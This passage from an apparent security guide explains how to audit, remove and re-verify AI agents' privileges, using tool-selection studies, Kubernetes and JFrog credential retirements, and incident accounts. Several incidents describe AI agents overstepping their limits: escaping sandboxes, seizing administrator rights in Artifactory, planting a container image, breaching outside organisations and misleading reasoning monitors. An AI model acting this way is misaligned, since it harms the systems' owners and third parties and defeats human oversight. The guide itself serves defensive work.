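A cheaper idea is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. In some runs, each tool's description ended with a label giving its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. In others, the agent had an instruction to prefer the least privilege and to retry at the same level after an error. The first call to each ordinary tool always failed, and a second call always worked. The largest model in the Qwen family that they tested, Qwen3.5-397B, gave these results:

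| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved early use of powerful tools, but mostly by delaying it. The agent typically tried each ordinary tool once and then switched to a powerful one, although retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. Adding the instruction made the agent more likely to retry. Labels with irrelevant information, such as response times, did not reduce the problem for any of the eight models.

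Results varied between models. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction alone led to more safe completions than the combination did. Claude rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only about a fifth of the tasks without help because it usually stopped and reported the errors. Stopping counts against it in the test, but many operators would prefer that to an agent that works around the errors.

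Xu's results look much better, but nothing had failed before the models chose. Six leading models were told to add as little authority as possible and chose from lists of sufficient permissions. In 99% of 1,708 decisions, they avoided any permission that allowed everything another option did and more. In 22.1% of decisions, however, another option was at least as small on all four measures and smaller on at least one.

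These experiments used simulated tools or fixed lists, and newer models may do better, but it is still unwise to let the agent choose when the wrong choice could do serious harm. The auditor should have a powerful tool removed if the coding agent doesn't need it, or made available only when needed if the agent needs it occasionally. Labels and instructions are worth adding for the tools that remain. The labels must come from a source the agent's input can't change, because in a smaller trial the models still largely followed them when 30% of the costs were random.

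### When removal breaks the work

The most common objection to removing old access is that something will stop working and nobody will remember why. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much restrictions can impair coding agents' work. They gave 12 agents 89 tasks, first with root access, an open network and freely editable files, then under stricter policies. The strictest policy removed root access, limited the network to a fixed list of destinations and allowed file changes only in a small area.

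Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. In some cases, losing root access caused most of the drop in success. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, succeeded in 71.9% of attempts with full access, 56.6% without root and 53.9% under the strictest policy.

However, only seven of the 89 tasks became impossible. The benchmark's own solution still worked for 50, and for the remaining 32, Davidovich and colleagues wrote new solutions that complied with the policy. So when an agent fails a task after losing a privilege, its usual method may need the privilege even though the task does not. The auditor should look for another method before restoring the access.

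The policy was also the same for every task, and nobody told the agents about it, so they discovered each limit through an error. Removing only what a particular task doesn't need should cause fewer failures. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that a refusal should give its reason and any alternative that needs less privilege, which might save an agent some wasted attempts. The extra failures in the experiment were mostly runs that reached the time limit or ended with a wrong answer, so a team that restricts an agent should check the quality of the agent's work as well as its error messages.

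None of this will find a yearly job that everyone has forgotten. Removing access in stages, with a quick way to restore it, is a better safeguard than keeping every old privilege in case somebody needs it.

### False refusals and misleading task descriptions

Narrow rules also block legitimate work. If a system like Noyan's asked a person to approve every missing permission, it would interrupt more than one task in five. The person would soon approve most requests without much thought, as users of coding agents already do.

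Rules against dangerous combinations of permissions can be especially prone to blocking legitimate tasks. Noyan tested three of them without the model that predicts each task's permissions. One prohibited an agent from having permission both to read uploaded files and to make web requests. It blocked 31% of the data department's legitimate tasks, because every agent in the department could read uploaded files whether or not its task involved any. Across all departments, the rules blocked 57 tasks, 56 of which would never have used both permissions in a forbidden pair. Noyan suggests checking for the combination when the agent tries to use it, but has not tested this.

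A task description may also be too vague to show what the agent needs. "Sort out the payments bug" could mean reading one file or changing a live database. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a system that authorises only the operations a task implies and asks the user about anything else. Its tests include vague and precise versions of the same tasks, and 634 attempted calls that departed from what the user asked for. Asking makes sense when the description is unclear, but a task template with a required field for the repository or database would avoid many of the questions.

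Manipulated task descriptions are harder to deal with. Noyan acknowledges that the model would grant too much if an attacker altered the description, and all 600 tasks in the study were legitimate. The system should therefore decide what to grant based on the user's original request, before the agent reads any outside text, and no description should be able to raise the limits set for the agent's role.

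The same care applies when a person or service approves a request. Parkinson and colleagues want the explanation to come from facts the approving system already has, since an attacker may control what the agent writes. If the coding agent reads in a false ticket that a release has failed, it may pass that claim on in good faith. The service that can undo releases should check the release record instead.

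## Removing old access and checking that it is gone

The review of the coding agent ended with 23 privileges to remove. Somebody still has to withdraw each one without breaking other people's work, then confirm that the agent can no longer use it. Teams can easily skip the confirmation, because leftover access causes no errors or complaints.

### Removing shared access in stages

If only the agent uses a privilege, its operators can withdraw it the same day and check that the agent's tasks still succeed. Shared resources need more care because other programs may still depend on them. For example, the coding agent can read an old test database with no known owner. The platform team can cut off the agent's access at once, then retire the database for everyone else in five stages.

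| Stage | What the platform team does | Whom it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Announce | Tells every team the closing date and what to use instead | People who know they depend on the database |
| Log | Records each remaining use, with the account and program | Programs that run regularly |
| Switch off briefly | Refuses all access for an hour, then restores it | Programs that fail without it |
| Disable | Refuses all access but keeps the data and settings | Rare jobs, which the team can quickly rescue |
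| Delete | Removes the database, its accounts and every copy of its keys | Nobody, if the earlier stages lasted long enough |

People who read the announcement may not know that a former colleague's script uses the database. The log will show the script only if it runs during the logging period. The brief switch-off shows whether the script needs the database and lets the team practise restoring access while everyone is at work. The disabled stage should last longer than the gap between runs of the least frequent job, so more than a year for a yearly job.

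### How Kubernetes retired its permanent tokens

Kubernetes developers followed most of these stages when they retired an old kind of credential. Programs in a Kubernetes cluster prove their identity with tokens that belong to service accounts. Kubernetes used to create a token for every service account automatically, and these tokens never expired. The newer tokens last an hour by default and stop working when Kubernetes deletes the pod (a group of containers) they belong to. *KEP-2799* (2021), the design document for the retirement, set out the order of the changes.

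| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 1.22 | Programs normally receive the new short-lived tokens |
| 1.24 | Kubernetes stops creating permanent tokens automatically |
| 1.26 to 1.28 | Developers introduce and complete tracking of when anything last used each old token |
| 1.28 to 1.30 | Developers introduce and complete the clean-up, which is on by default from 1.29 |

Kubernetes first stopped creating the tokens, so their number could only fall during the later stages. It then began tracking their use. If a token has no recorded use, Kubernetes treats the day tracking began as the day the token was last used. If that date is missing, the clean-up removes nothing.

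Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* describes how Kubernetes removes unused tokens. Every 24 hours, a program looks for automatically created tokens that no pod has mounted and that nothing has used for a year, and marks them invalid. Anyone who then presents one gets an error, and Kubernetes records the attempt in its audit log. An administrator can reactivate the token. If nothing uses it for another year, Kubernetes deletes it. Administrators can change these periods.

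Suppose tracking began on a cluster on 1 March 2025. A token unused since then would become invalid around 1 March 2026, and Kubernetes would delete it around 1 March 2027. A yearly job that ran on 10 April 2025 and next runs on 14 April 2026 would fail because its token became invalid a few days earlier, but an administrator could get the job working again the same day.

The Kubernetes clean-up only removes unused tokens, so a token that an agent tries every week stays valid indefinitely, even if the agent doesn't need it. The clean-up also ignores permanent tokens created by hand, which Kubernetes still allows. An auditor therefore can't assume that a cluster running version 1.30 or later has no permanent tokens. The designers also had no good way to detect programs that read tokens directly from the cluster's storage, so some of those programs might have failed without appearing in any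 measurement.

The new tokens may last longer than they seem to. Kubernetes extends token lifetimes to one year by default to ease the transition from the old tokens, according to a configuration check published by the security company Tenable. Tenable advises switching this off, since a stolen token could otherwise work for a long time. The extension is itself a compatibility exception, and it will remain after the transition unless somebody turns it off.

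### JFrog's timetable

JFrog has retired API keys for Artifactory and is still retiring a set of old interfaces. Each user could have only one API key, so several programs had to share it, and revoking it cut them all off. JFrog says administrators also couldn't monitor or manage users' keys. *Deprecations in Process* records that JFrog stopped the creation of new keys at the end of September 2024 and ended the use of existing ones three months later. JFrog also gave customers instructions for logging how their users signed in.

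The old interfaces that let administrators manage Artifactory's users, groups, tokens and permissions are taking longer to remove. JFrog began moving these functions to new interfaces in release 7.49.3, when its *Updates to the Security APIs* described the old ones as "planned to be deprecated at a later stage". JFrog will now remove them from its cloud service on 30 January 2027. For customers who run Artifactory themselves, the January version will disable the interfaces through a setting, which starts a 90-day grace period, and the April version will remove them.

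An undated JFrog page, apparently from 2024 or earlier, already described an interface for refreshing tokens as "being deprecated". It is unclear whether agents exploited this same interface at OpenAI in June 2026, because OpenAI calls the one they used only a legacy token-refresh endpoint. The 2027 date may not apply to the refresh interface, since JFrog's list of interfaces it will remove includes old ones for viewing and revoking tokens but none for refreshing them. An auditor should treat "deprecated" as a statement about the supplier's plans, because an agent can still reach a deprecated interface until somebody blocks or removes it.

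### How much time to allow

Customers need time to switch because the replacements often work differently. JFrog's old request for creating a user also replaced any existing user of the same name, while the new one can only create users. A script that relied on the old behaviour needs rewriting and testing, and its author may have left. A supplier can't see most of these scripts, so it has good reason to give long notice.

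The drawback is that the old interface stays open to everyone, including customers who never use it. Google took eight years to stop new installations of apps that avoided Android's 2015 permission rule. JFrog's removal also depends on customers installing the new version, so anyone who stays on an older version will keep the old interfaces after April 2027.

A company that runs agents knows what its own sandboxes do, so it can block an interface there long before the supplier removes it. OpenAI did this on 5 and 6 July 2026, within about a day of finding the compromise, and its agents could still install packages. The best arrangement is therefore to withdraw access from agents immediately and give people's scripts the longer deadline. If one of those scripts would stop working, the company can exempt only that script and set an end date for the exemption.

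### Access that survives its removal

Deleting an account doesn't always end its access at once. In August 2026, JFrog published CVE-2026-66376, a flaw in Artifactory that could leave a deleted user's credentials valid "for a short period under specific conditions". JFrog fixed it in versions 7.146.35 and 7.161.16. CVE Field Guide's *Deleted users may temporarily retain access to JFrog Artifactory* (2026) rates its severity at 4.2 out of 10, which seems fair when the deleted user is a person who left the company on good terms. The delay could matter more when the user is an agent that is already using the account and can create a new one before the old one stops working.

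Some delays in removing access are by design. After an administrator deletes a service account, Kubernetes may accept its tokens for up to 60 seconds. Other services that verify a token's signature and expiry date without checking with Kubernetes that the account still exists will accept the token until it expires. A token with a year left could therefore keep working for a year after its account is deleted. Kubernetes keeps no central list of the short-lived tokens it has issued, and administrators can't revoke them individually. They have to delete the pod or recreate the service account.

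According to JFrog, the old Artifactory interface for revoking tokens returns a success message even if the token never existed. An administrator who mistyped a token's identifier would therefore see that message while the real token kept working. The replacement interface returns a different response when it can't find the token. Its token list also shows what each token permits and when it was last used, which makes the list more useful to auditors.

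Closing one route may leave another route to the same place open. During the July repair, OpenAI blocked the faulty token paths in Artifactory, but three days later agents obtained tokens valid for a year through a path behind the service's web interface. OpenAI reports that later attempts to gain administrator rights failed. OpenAI's timeline also records messages between agents on a second copy of Artifactory in June, so a team that closes a route has to check every copy of the service.

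Even a careful shutdown can miss something. OpenAI staff had reported by 23 July that all jobs using the research model behind the attack, or related models, had stopped. Six days later, they found another version from the same family still running with little traffic.

### Test environments that were supposed to be offline

Anthropic's 2026 incidents show what can happen when nobody confirms that a sandbox is closed. Claude models were doing security exercises in which they had to retrieve hidden text from a target machine. The instructions described the environments as simulations with no internet access, but they were connected to the internet, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases on 30 July, and the company's September assessment added a fourth.

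The same outside partner had built all four exercises. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the first three incidents to a misconfiguration inside the partner's environment. These seem to have been configuration mistakes, not inherited privileges, but trying to reach an outside server from each environment before starting the exercise would reveal either. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

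The connection went unnoticed for months. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't begin its review until OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from exercises in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. That search missed transcripts from other exercises with internet access. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR.

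Anthropic then ran a wider search, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and using Claude to review the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It was better than the earlier search because it did not depend on anyone's belief about which environments had internet access.

Reading the models' reasoning would not have been a reliable substitute. One model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic later ran its new reasoning monitors on that transcript, they missed the incident because they accepted the model's reasoning.

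Anthropic also argues that a model should behave well when other protections fail. Newer models do better, but they still need isolation. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards.

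In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a commentary for the security company Sophos, McKerchar advises assuming that an agent can reach the whole internet until its containment is proven. An auditor should apply this rule to any environment somebody else built. The records should include the date the environment was last tested, as well as any statement from a partner that it is offline.

### Testing from inside the sandbox

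The auditor can rerun the harmless tests from the inventory under the agent's identity and record whether each removed privilege is now refused. Each test needs a second request that should succeed, such as fetching a permitted package. If both fail, the network may be down, so the failed test doesn't show that the privilege is gone.

For network tests, the organisation should use an outside server it controls and check that server's log, because a request may get out even if no reply comes back to the sandbox. The auditor should also test whether each permitted service will forward a request. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked a direct connection, but the agent still got out through Artifactory.

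A refusal shows only that one known route is closed, so indirect reach still belongs on the inventory even when every test passes.

How often a team should repeat the tests depends on how quickly an agent could use old access that has returned. If access returns at a random moment and the team tests every T days, it stays open for T/2 days on average and T days at worst. Weekly tests would leave it open for three and a half days on average, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face gained administrator-level access in less than 13 hours.

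The most important tests should run automatically whenever a sandbox starts, and the task should not begin if a forbidden request succeeds. The full set can run at fixed intervals and after every change, including changes outside the sandbox, such as a new version of the package service.

### Alerts on retired access

Nothing should be using a credential or interface after it is retired. Any attempt means that somebody missed a program that still uses it, an agent is exploring, or an attacker has found an old key. All three deserve attention, and false alarms should be rare. Kubernetes counts attempts to use invalidated tokens and names the token in the audit log. The team should keep a similar record after disabling access, but it must also confirm that the system refuses the requests.

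Someone also has to act on an alert. OpenAI's tools detected a suspicious scan on 27 June, but the on-call staff let the exercise continue. Under OpenAI's new procedure, the most serious alerts from its reasoning monitors go to staff at any hour. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The same default is sensible for alerts about retired access, because pausing one agent usually does much less harm than letting it continue through a route that should have been closed.

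### Rebuilding after a compromise

If an agent has had administrator rights, its operators can't rely on a list of what it changed. The agent may have created accounts, copied keys or altered files that the next sandbox will use. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents used a flaw in Artifactory to replace a trusted container image in its cache with their own. Any later container that requested the trusted image could have received the replacement. OpenAI found no evidence that any did, but deleting the agents' accounts would not have removed the replacement.

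From 20 July, after that month's repair had failed, OpenAI reinstalled the host machines it knew were compromised and began rebuilding the cluster, its Kubernetes environment, the database and the storage. Rebuilding takes more work than a repair, but the operators don't have to find every hidden change. They still have to replace every credential the compromised systems held, because a stolen key would still work on the new machines.

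Rebuilding a system from a compromised copy can restore the access that the rebuild was meant to remove. Agents created administrator accounts in Artifactory on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered the compromise on 5 July. Restoring a backup from 1 July would have brought those accounts back. The safest source is the supplier's installation file, combined with settings that the agents could never change.

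### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's main change to its research sandboxes is to forbid high-risk jobs from reaching the internet, either directly or indirectly through another service. Those that need web content can get it only from a service that supplies cached pages. Besides removing Artifactory, OpenAI said it was isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that jobs can reach.

High-risk code must run in a virtual machine, with one set of network limits around the machine and an independent set around the cluster. OpenAI also added controls to stop a job from changing its own network limits. On 19 July, agents had created components that could pass internet traffic into OpenAI's internal systems, which showed why these controls were needed. An audit of only the routes on the original inventory would have missed these components.

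OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether controls work, and decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them. It is also developing tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses. Repeating the tests makes sense because, as OpenAI notes, security gaps often arise from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. A reviewer who approves each change separately could easily miss the gap they create together.

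The plan addresses the right failures, but much of it was still in progress when OpenAI published it in August. OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but Anthropic's experience suggests that such a monitor can fail when a model's reasoning is misleading. According to Green, an OpenAI agent used DNS to reach a remote chatbot in late September, so at least one indirect route was still open.

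### How old access comes back

Restoring an old sandbox image brings back whatever keys and scripts it contained. A team that copies last year's project may copy its exceptions too. Emergency fixes also often bring back old access, because the person who restores it at night is thinking about the failed job and may forget to remove it again.

Reversing an update can bring back old types of credentials. If an administrator turns off the Kubernetes change that stopped automatic token creation, Kubernetes starts making permanent tokens again, according to its design document. Turning the change back on stops this but doesn't remove the tokens created in the meantime. Turning token tracking off and on also resets its start date, which can give unused tokens another full year.

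An expiry date that actually ends access limits damage much more than a reminder that somebody can ignore. The owner should get a warning beforehand and have to confirm that the current task still needs the privilege. If the owner has left, the access should end unless a new owner accepts it. Access restored in an emergency needs a much shorter limit, perhaps a day or a week, and its own entry in the privilege record.

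A change review should compare what the agent can reach with what the organisation has approved. Let A be the set of approved privileges and G the set that a new round of tests finds:

- returned or unapproved access = G − A
- approved access that no longer works = A − G

Suppose the coding agent has its 17 approved privileges, and in March 2027 the platform team restores an older image after a failed update. New tests show that the agent has 19 privileges, 16 of them approved. The total has risen by only two, but three privileges should not be there, including the key to the old test database, and one approved privilege is missing because the old image doesn't have the credential for the new read-only package account.

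The team should remove the three extra privileges before the agent runs again and restore the missing one. It also needs to correct or delete the old image, or the next person who restores it will bring the three privileges back.
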